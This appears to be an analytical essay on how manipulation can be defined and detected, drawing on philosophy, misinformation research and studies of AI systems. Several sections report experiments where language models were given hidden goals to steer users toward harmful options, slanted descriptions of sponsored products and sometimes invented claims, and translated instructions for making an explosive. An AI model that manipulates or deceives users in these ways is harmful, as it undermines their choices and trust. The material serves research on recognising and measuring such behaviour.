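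1. A aims to persuade B of a claim,
2. A believes that the claim is true and justified,
3. A knows of accurate information that B might take as important evidence against it,
4. A deliberately leaves this information out, for fear that it would mislead B, and
5. B has no compelling reason to expect A to do so.

Anna could give exactly the same speech without meeting these conditions. If she had never heard of the facts, she couldn't be suppressing them. If she left them out only because she thought they were a distraction and wanted a good discussion rather than a win, Breakey thinks it would be wrong to call her manipulative. And if she were speaking for one side in a formal debate, Bob should expect a one-sided case. Breakey makes similar exceptions for lawyers whose jury knows that the rules exclude some evidence, salespeople, politicians, people in open quarrels, and scientists who don't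 bring up conspiracy theories. The exceptions don't apply when expectations are unclear, for example if Anna thinks she is obviously an advocate but Bob takes her for a neutral guide.

The arsenic pair and Anna's speech are enough to show that the same words can be manipulative in one case and not in another. They leave open whether a few sentences are manipulative whenever someone uses them to influence another person. But such a sentence would be hard to identify by its wording, since almost any candidate also appears harmlessly in novels and in leaflets that warn against manipulation.

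### What context can add

The messages in each pair differ in something other than wording, and annotators or programs could often have that information. They need to know what Tonya is planning to tell the guilt appeals apart, and they need a test of the well to tell the messages about arsenic apart. "Have you thought about Saturday?" is an ordinary question the first time and nagging the fifteenth, and the earlier messages show which it is. "I'd be very disappointed if you didn't come" is friendly from an old friend, but it is pressure from a manager talking about unpaid work on a Sunday.

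Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, give some idea of what a reader misses without background knowledge. They used a language model to mark the propagandistic phrases in 4,534 tweets that earlier annotators had labelled as Russian propaganda. The model, which had no background information about the situation, marked nothing in 94 of them. The team read these 94 and judged that 30 contained fairly clear propaganda, which a reader without the background could easily mistake for opinion or news. Thirty is a small share of 4,534, but all the tweets had already been labelled propaganda, so the test doesn't show how often the model would have marked phrases in honest ones.

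People also struggled to classify these tweets. For each of 355 of them, three annotators chose the main technique from a list of 14, and all three agreed on fewer than 8% of the tweets. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.12. Agreement was low partly because many tweets used several techniques and the annotators had to pick one.

Even full knowledge of the circumstances may not be enough to tell whether a message is manipulative. A third salesman might trust a laboratory report without knowing it is wrong, and say the same words as the liar, about the same clean well, to the same family. If the liar manipulates them and he doesn't, the difference lies in what the two men believe and intend. The argument from identical words therefore also works against the view that a message is manipulative because of its wording together with the facts, the relationship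 and the earlier conversation.

### True statements that mislead

Omission is the hardest kind of manipulation to find in a text, because the text may contain no false claim to look up. Suppose ten trials have tested a herbal sleeping pill and only two found a benefit. An advertisement reads, "In two clinical trials, people slept better." Someone who checks this sentence will find both trials and conclude that it is accurate. To see what is wrong, the checker has to search for trials the advertisement doesn't mention and then find out whether the advertiser knew about them.

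The philosopher Dan Williams makes a similar point in a 2023 essay for Boston Review. He argues that cherry-picking works so well because the chosen facts are true and the audience can't see how they were chosen.

Every message leaves out almost everything, so an omission means little unless the missing information matters. People on different sides of a dispute will disagree about what matters. Anna thinks the facts about fetal development are beside the point, and Bob might think they are central. Breakey's conditions don't require deciding who is right, since they depend only on whether Anna suspects that Bob would find the facts important. But an annotator then has to know what Anna knew about the subject and what she thought about Bob, and neither is in her speech.

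Including the missing fact doesn't always solve the problem. Breakey counts evidence as suppressed if a persuader mentions it only in the fine print so that nobody will notice it. But leading with the best arguments is fine, and so is leaving out a minor objection for lack of time, at least until there has been time to raise it.

These difficulties discourage research on the subject. According to an article in Scientific American, researchers who study obviously false claims avoid criticism from reviewers but miss most of the problem, while those who study misleading claims that aren't false are much more open to charges of bias. Jevin West, a computational social scientist quoted by the Pulitzer Center, also considers falsehood too narrow a test, because plenty of true statements are completely misleading.

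Selection is easier to see across many messages. A reader can't tell from one accurate report of a burglary by an immigrant how the newspaper chooses its stories. But someone who compared a year of its crime reports with police records could find out whether it is more likely to report burglaries by immigrants than other burglaries. That would be evidence about the newspaper's choices in general, but it wouldn't be enough to show that a particular report was manipulative.

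### Pressure and trickery

Pressure may be easier to find than omission. Irving's threat to sulk can't influence Tonya unless she realises he will sulk, whereas a trick usually fails if the target sees through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this difference as an objection to the view that manipulation is always hidden, since nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. If the target has to notice the pressure, one might expect a reader of the conversation to notice it too.

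The students who labelled MultiManip, the dataset of *Survivor* conversations, give this idea mixed support. They told Khanna and colleagues that intimidation was particularly hard to recognise without an explicit threat, and that they sometimes confused it with rationalisation. Evasion and feigned innocence, which look more like trickery, were generally easier. But this conflicts with the agreement scores in the same paper, which seem to be the average number of students, out of five, who chose each technique:

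| Closer to pressure | Score | Closer to trickery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandishing anger | 2.77 | Evasion | 2.00 |
| Intimidation | 2.30 | Rationalisation | 2.00 |
| Shaming or belittling | 2.22 | Denial | 1.90 |
| Accusation | 1.80 | Feigning innocence | 1.78 |

Khanna and colleagues do not sort the techniques into these two groups, and someone else might sort them differently. Sorted this way, pressure averages about 2.3 and trickery about 1.9, which slightly supports the idea that pressure is more visible. But each score comes from only 9 to 12 conversations, and accusation scores almost as low as feigned innocence.

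The students' complaint about intimidation still makes sense. Their instructions defined it as using *veiled* threats, which are worded so that they don't look like threats. In one conversation they found hard, a contestant asks, "Do you want to ask me that question again?" That could be a warning or just a weary reply. The students also pointed out that anger often shows in the voice, which a transcript leaves out.

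Pressure has to be clear to its target, who can hear the tone and remembers what happened last time, but it needn't be clear to a stranger reading a transcript. It is still easier to identify than omission, because the target of a veiled threat can usually explain why it was a threat, whereas Bob can't tell anyone which facts Anna kept from him.

### Does misinformation have fingerprints?

Wording can still be evidence of manipulation even if the same words are manipulative in one case and innocent in another. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the wording appears in manipulative messages than in innocent ones. Philosophers can invent any number of paired cases with identical wording without ruling out such a difference. Finding out whether it exists requires counting how often the wording appears in each kind of message.

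Researchers have done much of this counting for misinformation, which differs somewhat from manipulation. Misinformation includes honest mistakes, which aren't manipulation, and Anna's speech may be manipulation even though it contains no false sentences. But misinformation researchers also disagree about whether the problem can be identified from the text.

Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at ESADE Business School, argued in 2022 that misinformation has "fingerprints". He compared reliable news with clickbait, conspiracy theories, fake news, hate speech, junk science and rumours, using more than 92,000 articles. The misinformation had a 15% less varied vocabulary and simpler grammar. It was ten times more negative in tone and appealed 37% more to moral values.

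Other work also finds more emotional language in misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument and rhetoric in health misinformation than in factual information. *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* (2025) reports more emotional and fear-related words in false stories about COVID-19, but without the emotional punctuation that might have made readers suspicious.

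Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist who co-wrote the consensus statement, goes further in his book *Foolproof*. He describes six techniques as the "DNA" of misinformation: discrediting critics, playing on emotion, polarising people, impersonating others, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. Williams rejects this idea in his essay, which is a review of the book. He argues that whether a claim is true depends on the world and not on any feature of the claim itself, so nobody can tell whether fraud decided an election by studying the sentence that says it did.

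Williams also finds van der Linden's techniques in reliable and admirable material. Good newspapers discredit cranks, and *Foolproof* itself tries to discredit people who spread misinformation. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is highly emotional. Feminists and anti-racists have polarised opinion, and senior Catholic clergy really did conspire to cover up child abuse. On this view, misinformation differs because it discredits the *wrong* sources, and a reader has to know something about the sources to see that.

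This is the argument from identical words again, applied to truth instead of manipulation. It counts against the claim that misinformation has a DNA, if that means a feature that all misinformation has and reliable information lacks. It doesn't count against Carrasco-Farré's averages, because false articles could be more emotional overall even though some true ones are more emotional than the typical false one.

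The averages have weaknesses too. Hate speech and clickbait are defined partly by their style, so it isn't surprising that comparing styles can pick them out. The "ten times more negative" figure may sound more dramatic than it is, because reliable news was close to neutral and a small difference is a large multiple of a number near zero. We also can't tell from an average difference of 15% in vocabulary how well anyone could sort individual articles, because that depends on how much articles of each kind vary. And Carrasco-Farré himself worries that reputable news organisations are tempted to copy the style of misinformation to attract readers, which would make style less useful for telling the two apart.

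The definition of misinformation also matters. In the Undark podcast *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), van der Linden defines it broadly enough to include content with a kernel of truth presented out of context. That seems sensible, given how much damage such content can do. But the definition then covers selective truth, which a careful writer can present in the same sober style as a good newspaper. The telltale features that researchers found in junk science and rumours may not appear in such writing.

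### Teaching people to spot techniques

If the techniques were a good guide, people who learned to recognise them should get better at telling true from false. Van der Linden and his colleagues developed an online game called *Bad News* to teach people to recognise them. Players pretend to run a fake-news business and earn a badge for mastering each of the six techniques. The game is based on inoculation theory, according to which a weak dose of manipulation helps people resist stronger doses later.

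An early randomised trial, *Good News about Bad News* (2020), found that the game lowered people's ratings of how reliable fake posts were by 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a medium to large effect. However, the researchers had written the posts themselves. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) explains that in most such tests, researchers chose the misinformation posts because they used one of the techniques, not because they were false. A player who had learned to distrust those techniques would therefore do well even if the techniques were a poor guide to the truth.

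There is another problem. Suppose that before training, a reader rejects 50% of false headlines and 20% of true ones, and that afterwards she rejects 80% and 50%. She now catches many more false headlines, but she may simply have become more suspicious of everything. Suppose also that 50 of every 1,000 headlines she sees are false:

| | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected |
|---|---|---|
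| **Before training** | 25 of 50 | 190 of 950 |
| **After training** | 40 of 50 | 475 of 950 |

She has correctly flagged 15 more false stories but wrongly flagged 285 more true ones. To separate suspicion from skill, researchers can measure how often a person rates a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always rates the true headline higher. If training only makes people rate every headline one point lower, the order stays the same and so does the area.

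According to Williams, the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham concluded in 2023 that the games mostly made people more sceptical in general. Van der Linden and his colleague Jon Roozenbeek had tried to guard against this problem by including two accurate headlines in one study, and players trusted these as much as before. But the headlines said that Donald Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen that year, which almost everyone already knew in 2019. Even a much more suspicious person would have had little reason to doubt them.

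The dispute continued in 2025. In October van der Linden (2025) announced a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies. It found that "prebunking", or warning people about misinformation before they meet it, helps them tell reliable from unreliable news without making them unduly sceptical. In December Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, reported no evidence that the game *Bad News* helped people tell true from fake Indian headlines.

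Both results could be correct, since prebunking covers much more than one game, and a pooled analysis can detect an improvement that a single study would miss. The meta-analysis deserves more weight on whether prebunking works in general, but whether it supports *technique-spotting* depends on the test items. If most of the unreliable items were included because they used the techniques, the original problem remains.

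Better recognition may also fade. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* (2023) found that a five-day game made people better at recognising misinformation, but the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up. Roozenbeek and colleagues found in 2022 that short videos made people more resistant to manipulation on social media, but it remained unclear whether the videos also led people to think more critically.

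Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, tested whether a browser extension they built could improve critical thinking. It highlights 14 propaganda techniques in news articles and, in some versions, explains them or adds background facts. About 500 people took part in five groups. Those who read an article with the tool scored higher on a critical-thinking questionnaire than a control group, but they lost this advantage as soon as they read another article without it. The tool's users also felt more aware of propaganda, but they were no better than anyone else at picking out propagandistic statements. Even the temporary gain is a little uncertain, because people with the tool read a different article from the control group, and the article itself may have made them think harder.

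## Definitions that turn on the speaker's intent or carelessness

Intent accounts define manipulation by what the speaker aims at or fails to care about, so they easily distinguish a salesman who makes up a claim that a well contains arsenic from one who says so because he trusts a mistaken laboratory report.

### Trying to lead someone astray

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives the best-known strong version of an intent-based definition. It describes a manipulator as adjusting three "levers" in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each has its own standards. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that bear on what they are deciding. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. To act manipulatively is to try to make someone fall short of these standards.

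In Noggle's example, a couple, Jack and Jill, are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is afraid that her employer is planning layoffs, and Jack reminds her of them so that she will be too anxious to resist him. What he says is true, and Jill's fear may be reasonable. The reminder counts as manipulation because Jack wants something irrelevant to weigh heavily in her decision.

Noggle considers whether the standards should be objective, the hearer's or the speaker's, and chooses the speaker's. Lying already works this way, since a person who asserts what he thinks is false has lied even if it turns out to be true. Noggle also thinks it makes little sense to forbid something that people can't tell they are doing, and speakers know their own standards. Claudia Mills had proposed a narrower definition in 1995, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Her manipulator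 offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and knows that they are bad. Noggle objects that this leaves out people who work on someone's desires or emotions without offering any reasons at all. (Some philosophers require the reasons to be bad in fact, whatever the speaker thinks of them.)

On Noggle's account, a vivid description of starving children is moral persuasion if the speaker thinks their suffering deserves the sadness he is trying to produce, and playing on the emotions if he doesn't.

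The account is hard to apply. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, we have to know how much anger he thinks the situation calls for, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected his words to have. Noggle admits that we can rarely find this out about strangers. He concludes that societies should teach people to feel guilty about manipulating others instead of trying to punish them for it. His pessimism is reasonable if we can only observe Smith, but an experimenter can sometimes change Smith's situation and see what he does.

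### The sincere zealot

On Noggle's account, a preacher who frightens his congregation about vaccines with arguments full of mistakes isn't manipulating anyone if he believes what he says. Noggle accepts this result for a racist who sincerely tries to spread racial fear, though he adds that the racist may be doing something worse than manipulation. He also accepts it for an advertiser who believes his own advertisements, a case that Gillian Brock put to him as a counterexample. Noggle replies that the advertiser isn't manipulating anyone, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying.

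The comparison with lying works well for the preacher's mistaken arguments but less well for his methods. If he thinks the truth about vaccines is too important to leave to argument, he might keep his congregation up all night and chant at them until they give in. He would still be trying to move them towards what he considers true beliefs and fitting emotions, so Noggle would have to call this "non-rational counselling". Breakey's Anna probably wouldn't count as a manipulator either. She keeps facts about fetal development from Bob because she thinks they would mislead him, so by her own standards she is improving his thinking.

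Under a definition based on intent, a salesperson who convinces himself that his pitch is true stops being a manipulator, even though he says the same things to the same customers.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, raises the opposite objection to the account, that people can seem to manipulate without wanting anyone's thinking to go wrong. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he made. He wants her to eat, but it's hard to name a faulty belief or emotion that he wants her to have. In another case, a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins an election by giving good arguments for protecting it.

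Mark is a better counterexample than the politician. Noggle could reply that Mark wants Carola to give his feelings more weight than they deserve, but Mark may well think they deserve that much. It is less clear that the politician manipulates her voters, because they heard good reasons and responded to them. Many people would call her a hypocrite rather than a manipulator.

### Recklessness and carelessness

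Marcia Baron's definition, as the Encyclopedia reports it, requires less than Noggle's. Her manipulator aims to get the other person to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. He needn't want anyone to go astray, or even be aware of this aim. Mark clearly fits this definition, and so does a preacher who uses whatever works.

In an example from Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks don't pay her enough attention. The presents make them feel guilty. As Manne tells the story, that seems to be the purpose of the presents, although Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

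A defender of the strong version can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives, but will find it harder to say the same of small children and people who manipulate out of habit. The Encyclopedia calls it counterintuitive to say that young children can't act manipulatively because they can't form complicated intentions. If Joan does count as manipulative, her own testimony is poor evidence, since she would honestly deny it. It would be more informative to know whether the presents stop once the relatives start visiting every week.

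Klenk defines manipulation as *negligent* influence, which doesn't require an aim of leading anyone astray. A manipulator picks whatever method gets results without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person, whereas a persuader wants people to change their minds because they see reasons to. According to Klenk, a persuader would have chosen a different method if the one used had not revealed reasons, but a manipulator would not have. A method reveals reasons if it makes the person more likely to act on good reasons because she recognises them, and a picture or a display of emotion can do this as well as an argument.

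Carelessness explains why Mark, Joan and the vote-winning politician might belong in the same category, and it gives a sensible way to distinguish between zealots. Suppose someone shows the preacher that one of his statistics is wrong. He cares whether his sermons give people real reasons if he drops it, but not if he keeps it because it brings in donations.

Klenk adds the condition that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons, and says that breaking either condition is enough for manipulation. Taken literally, this counts a conscientious teacher as a manipulator if her careful explanation only confuses the class, which doesn't fit the idea that manipulation is a lack of care. The conditional about what the influencer would have done is the more plausible part of the account.

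Even that part covers much of ordinary life. People dress up for job interviews because it works, and few of them would stop if they learned that a smart jacket is no evidence of how well they do their work. Klenk accepts that lovers and parents often manipulate, and treats the question of when this is wrong as a separate moral judgement. His position is consistent, but a detector built on his definition would flag many harmless people.

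### Software without a human mind behind each message

Suppose a company's program tests thousands of notifications, keeps the ones that bring users back, and settles on "Your friends are wondering where you've been." A person who wrote this to make lonely users feel guilty would be manipulating them. But the program has no concept of guilt, and perhaps nobody at the company has read the message.

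The Encyclopedia lists several things one might say about such a case:

- Manipulation requires no state of mind, so the program manipulates.
- Manipulation requires intent, so it doesn't.
- The program manipulates in a looser sense, or does something "manipulation-like".
- Manipulation is a lack of concern for how one's influence works, and the program shows no such concern.
- The program's manipulativeness comes from its designers, who did not take enough care to prevent this.

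The program can count as careless, because Klenk's conditional depends only on what the influencer would have chosen. The program would have kept the notification even if it had revealed nothing to anyone, as long as it brought back just as many users. But the same is true of a thermostat-like program that happens to select only honest messages, so on this view its honest notifications would count as manipulative too. Attributing the carelessness to the designers avoids this problem, but then an investigator has to study the company rather than the program.

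*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* distinguishes *incentive* from *intent*, both of which the word "aim" can cover when applied to software. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. For example, a system that chooses posts for a user has an incentive to affect the user's mood if, in a causal diagram, one arrow leads from its choice of posts to the user's mood and another leads from the user's mood to the reward. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.

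Incentives are easier to establish because they come from the training set-up, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient. A system may never learn that making users anxious would benefit it. A language model can also learn to use guilt trips by imitating novels, without any reward for influencing the reader. Even an untrained system with random settings could produce a perfect guilt trip by chance.

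Requiring intent would exclude such accidents, but the paper found no agreement on how to measure intent. Leaving intent out also causes a problem. Many systems try actions at random during training to see what happens, and one of these might be covert, harmful and well rewarded without being part of any consistent pattern. The paper calls it somewhat too lax to count this as manipulation.

### The commission test

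Anyone who controls what a speaker stands to gain can test for some aims directly. Suppose an investment adviser earns a commission on fund A. We take 400 client files and randomly choose 200 for which he will earn the commission on fund B instead. The funds and their track records stay the same. If he recommends A to 80% of clients when A carries the commission and to 35% when B does, the 45-percentage-point difference comes from the commission, apart from chance. The test uses only his recommendations, so it works even if no client reads them.

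This experiment tests the speaker, but like an experiment on an audience, it measures only an average effect. About a third of the clients would have been advised to buy A whichever fund paid, so a single recommendation of A may well be honest.

What the result shows also depends on the definition of manipulation. An adviser whose recommendations depend on his commission is at least careless, but Noggle's account requires that he mislead clients by his own standards. To test whether he does, we could remove the commission, pay him for accuracy and ask which fund suits each client. If he now picks B for clients he had steered to A, he was probably misleading them knowingly. But he may instead have convinced himself that whichever fund pays him is better. Baron could still call him a manipulator in that case, even though he wouldn't meet Noggle's requirement.

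Holding the facts fixed while changing the commission can be difficult, because the adviser may take a high commission as a sign that his firm has checked the fund. Changing the commission would then change his evidence as well as his interests. And if his advice doesn't follow the commission, that rules out only the commission as his motive. He might still favour fund A because his brother runs it.

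A language model makes a better subject, because a researcher can give it the same client file twice, with no memory of the first attempt, and change only the commission. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes close to doing this with sponsored books. Models instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. They added caveats or warnings to the unsponsored books 55 points more often, and occasionally made things up about the sponsored ones. Without instructions to persuade, models described sponsored and unsponsored books in practically the same language.

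A single recommendation would not have shown this, because an honest enthusiast might also write "A dazzling, unforgettable novel". The slant is visible only in comparison with the unsponsored books. That comparison assumes the sponsored books weren't simply better, but the results without the instruction make that unlikely.

### A causal definition of intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this kind of test into a definition. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stay indoors, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If her car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would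 still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

The definition gives clear answers about the adviser. Say that he earns £100 if a client buys fund A, that she will buy it only if she believes it is the safest fund, and that praising it costs him effort worth £5:

| Situation | He praises A | He says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | £95 | £0 |
| She will believe A is safest in any case | £95 | £100 |
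| She will lose money in any case | £95 | £0 |

Guaranteeing her belief makes silence at least as good as praise, so he intends to cause the belief. Guaranteeing her loss gives him no reason to keep quiet, so he doesn't intend the loss, even if he knows it is coming. In general, the condition is

expected utility of the actual behaviour ≤ expected utility of an alternative, with the intended outcomes guaranteed.

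People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice might give to charity to help others, impress her friends and pay less tax. Ward and colleagues therefore let several outcomes satisfy the condition together, but only the smallest set that does so, which keeps side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter from counting as aims. The definition also takes circumstances into account. A video app that shows addictive clips intends the user to keep watching, but not on nights when he falls asleep with the app running, since he would have "watched" whatever it showed.

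The definition refers to the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to observe in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent's behaviour changes when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always chooses optimally, however its environment changes, and that changes course only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, was close enough to such an agent for the test to be useful.

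In one demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user mentioned an apple instead. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana", not "apple".

Another demonstration exposed a weakness in the test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating, or may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee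 the outcome. The commission test has the same weakness if the adviser treats a commission as information. These demonstrations also compare individual prompts, and language models can respond to small changes in wording, so a serious test would need many versions of each prompt.

Intending to change someone's belief isn't enough for manipulation, since a geometry teacher intends her pupils to believe Pythagoras's theorem. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reports broad agreement that deceivers intend to cause beliefs they think are false. The table shows that the adviser intends the client to believe that A is the safest fund. He deceives her only if he thinks this is false, and the accuracy payment was meant to reveal whether he does.

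The definition misses much of what people call manipulation. It covers only *direct* intent, so a known side effect such as the client's loss never counts, although criminal lawyers often treat nearly certain side effects as intended. Deception in this sense also leaves out Mark, who doesn't need Carola to believe anything false, and the preacher who has no idea whether his statistic is true. Testing for recklessness or carelessness requires a different intervention. Klenk suggests that causal models could capture his conditional. In one possible experiment, we tell the adviser that his favourite chart confuses clients but sells the fund just as well as a clear one. If he keeps using it, he doesn't care whether his clients understand.

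### Labels that come from the instructions

Researchers can instruct a model to pursue a hidden goal instead of testing whether it has one. They then record what it writes and label the text "manipulative" because of the instruction. This way, nobody has to guess the intention from the wording, which the students who labelled film dialogues had to do.

In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had three language models write conversations between a chatbot and a user. Each prompt gave a scenario, such as a family going through airport security, and several options, one of which the chatbot had to promote. Most prompts also named one of seven tactics from the Encyclopedia's list, including guilt trips, gaslighting and peer pressure. Others told the chatbot only to be persuasive, or to be helpful. Seven people then rated 553 of the conversations without relying on the prompts. They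 found manipulation in 84% of the conversations whose prompts named a tactic, 75% of those whose prompts asked only for persuasion and 10% of those whose prompts asked for helpfulness.

The 84% and the 75% are surprisingly close. Models may become manipulative when they try to persuade, as Contro and colleagues conclude, or raters may see manipulation in most hard selling, or both. Raters found gaslighting in 56% of the merely persuasive conversations, but they agreed rather poorly on what counted as gaslighting (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38, against 0.61 for manipulation in general).

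An account based on intent would label each conversation by its prompt. Those labels disagree with the raters' judgments in about one in six of the conversations that were meant to be manipulative. The prompts are also an imperfect guide to intent, because a single model wrote both sides of each conversation, which made the chatbot's "hidden aim" that of a fictional character.

Contro and colleagues tested classifiers using the raters' judgements as labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions but no training on the data, had an F1 score of 0.91 for manipulation in general, and a small model that they trained themselves had 0.81. The small model's score is barely better than the 0.80 or so that a program would have got by flagging everything, because roughly two thirds of the conversations were manipulative. Both models scored around 0.6 when averaged over all the categories, including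 the separate tactics, and Contro and colleagues don't consider either good enough for monitoring real chatbots.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots. Participants faced imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The neutral chatbot was meant to benefit the user. The manipulative one had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal plus a set of established psychological tactics.

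| Decisions that moved to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Emotional problems | 13% | 42% | 42% |

(The paper's abstract gives 36% instead of 28% for purchases with the neutral chatbot, and 62% instead of 61% with the hidden goal.) The tactics made hardly any difference to these decisions, although they produced somewhat larger changes in how people rated the products. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of people whose chatbot used the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose chatbot had only the hidden goal.

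Under an intent-based definition, both manipulative chatbots count as manipulating participants, even in conversations where the participant chose well. The results suggest that a detector of well-known tactics would miss a lot of manipulation. Even the chatbot with tactics mostly used pleasant ones, and guilt trips made up only 2% of its replies about purchases and 5% of those about emotional problems. But we can't tell from the study how much of the harm came from manipulation in particular, because no chatbot promoted the harmful options openly.

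A classifier trained on labels of this kind may learn to detect traces of the prompt rather than the speaker's aim. A crude example is the prompt template in *ChatbotManip*, which asked the model to finish with a score for how well the conversation represented the tactic. If researchers left the message with that score in the training data, the classifier would rely on the score instead of the conversation.

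Subtler marks are harder to remove. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how chatbots change people's beliefs, instructs its neutral chatbot to give balanced pros and cons and to ask open-ended questions where appropriate. A classifier distinguishing this chatbot from a manipulative one could do very well by looking for lists of pros and cons. It would flag a friend who says "Don't buy that car" as manipulative, but pass a salesman who lists six slanted advantages and two trivial drawbacks.

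A better comparison in the same study is between two manipulative conditions that have identical instructions about strategy, tactics and style, and differ only in the hidden incentive, which is prosocial in one of them. If a classifier could tell these conversations apart on new topics, it would have detected something about the goal, though perhaps only which option the chatbot favoured. If it couldn't, that would suggest that the wording reflects the tactics but not their purpose. Researchers can also vary a model's instructions and count the manipulative cues in its responses, as Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does.

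### Looking inside the model

A language model's aims, if it has any, must depend on the numbers it computes while producing its reply. Someone with access to those numbers could in principle look for an aim in them, which nobody can do with a salesman. In 2023, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treated this as a promising direction but had only indirect evidence for it. Researchers had found activity patterns in game-playing systems that corresponded to the status of the flag in capture-the-flag, and evidence that a language model trained on the written moves of a board game kept track of the position on the board.

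These findings concern what a system represents about its world, and its aims are harder to identify. According to the paper, an AI system may divide up the world differently from people, so its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone even if it has that effect. It can also be unclear what a pattern inside a model represents. If a pattern appears only when the model has a commission on fund A, it might represent the goal of selling A or just the presence of the word "commission" in the prompt. Researchers could test this by suppressing the pattern, leaving the prompt unchanged, and checking whether the model still recommends A to clients who would be better off with B.

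## Definitions that turn on bypassing or misleading the target's reason

Bypassing accounts define manipulation by how Irving's words affect Tonya's reasoning, which we might not know even if we knew exactly what he intended. Philosophers have developed several versions of this idea, which classify even ordinary cases differently.

### From bypassing reason to misleading it

Taken literally, bypassing a person's reason means changing what they do without any input from their deliberation. The usual example is a subliminal advertisement that flashes "Drink Coke" too briefly for viewers to notice and makes them want a Coke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that such advertisements work this way, but if they did, they would clearly be manipulative. In another example, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean who wants an academic named Beth to work harder hires psychologists who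 brainwash her into it.

Hardly anything in ordinary life literally bypasses a person's reason. Tonya still thinks about what to do when Irving makes her feel guilty or nags her, so none of his tactics would count as manipulation under a definition that requires literal bypassing.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers gaslighting and misdirection as well as subliminal messages. But Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to be hidden. It could be the outcome the influencer wants, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. If hiding the last of these were enough, any text by an AI system that didn't disclose its origin would be manipulative.

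Klenk also gives examples of manipulation in plain sight. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing to make the house smell homely, and the buyers know why. A website makes cancelling a subscription so tiresome that customers give up, even though they recognise the tactic. Designers call this a "roach motel". Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but that doesn't account for a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, since they know what he wants.

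A third approach accepts that the target is reasoning but claims that the reasoning has gone wrong. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) examines several versions of this idea and rejects them all. His first example is Jones, a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God and the Bible but quotes Scripture at rallies to win over religious conservatives. If the quotations win him votes, he has plausibly manipulated the voters without bypassing their reason, because he relies on them to infer that he shares their values and to treat this as a reason to vote for him.

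One might say that Jones *subverts* their reason instead. Gorin first takes this to mean putting people in a state of mind in which they can't reason properly, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law. But some manipulators only use a weakness that people already have. In one of Gorin's cases, a 90-year-old patient demands a scarce treatment that her doctor doesn't want to give her. The surgeon said that 90% of patients survive it. The doctor instead tells her, truthfully, that 10% don't, and she changes her mind. He hasn't frightened or confused her, but his wording of the survival rate has led her to make a choice that doesn't fit her own values.

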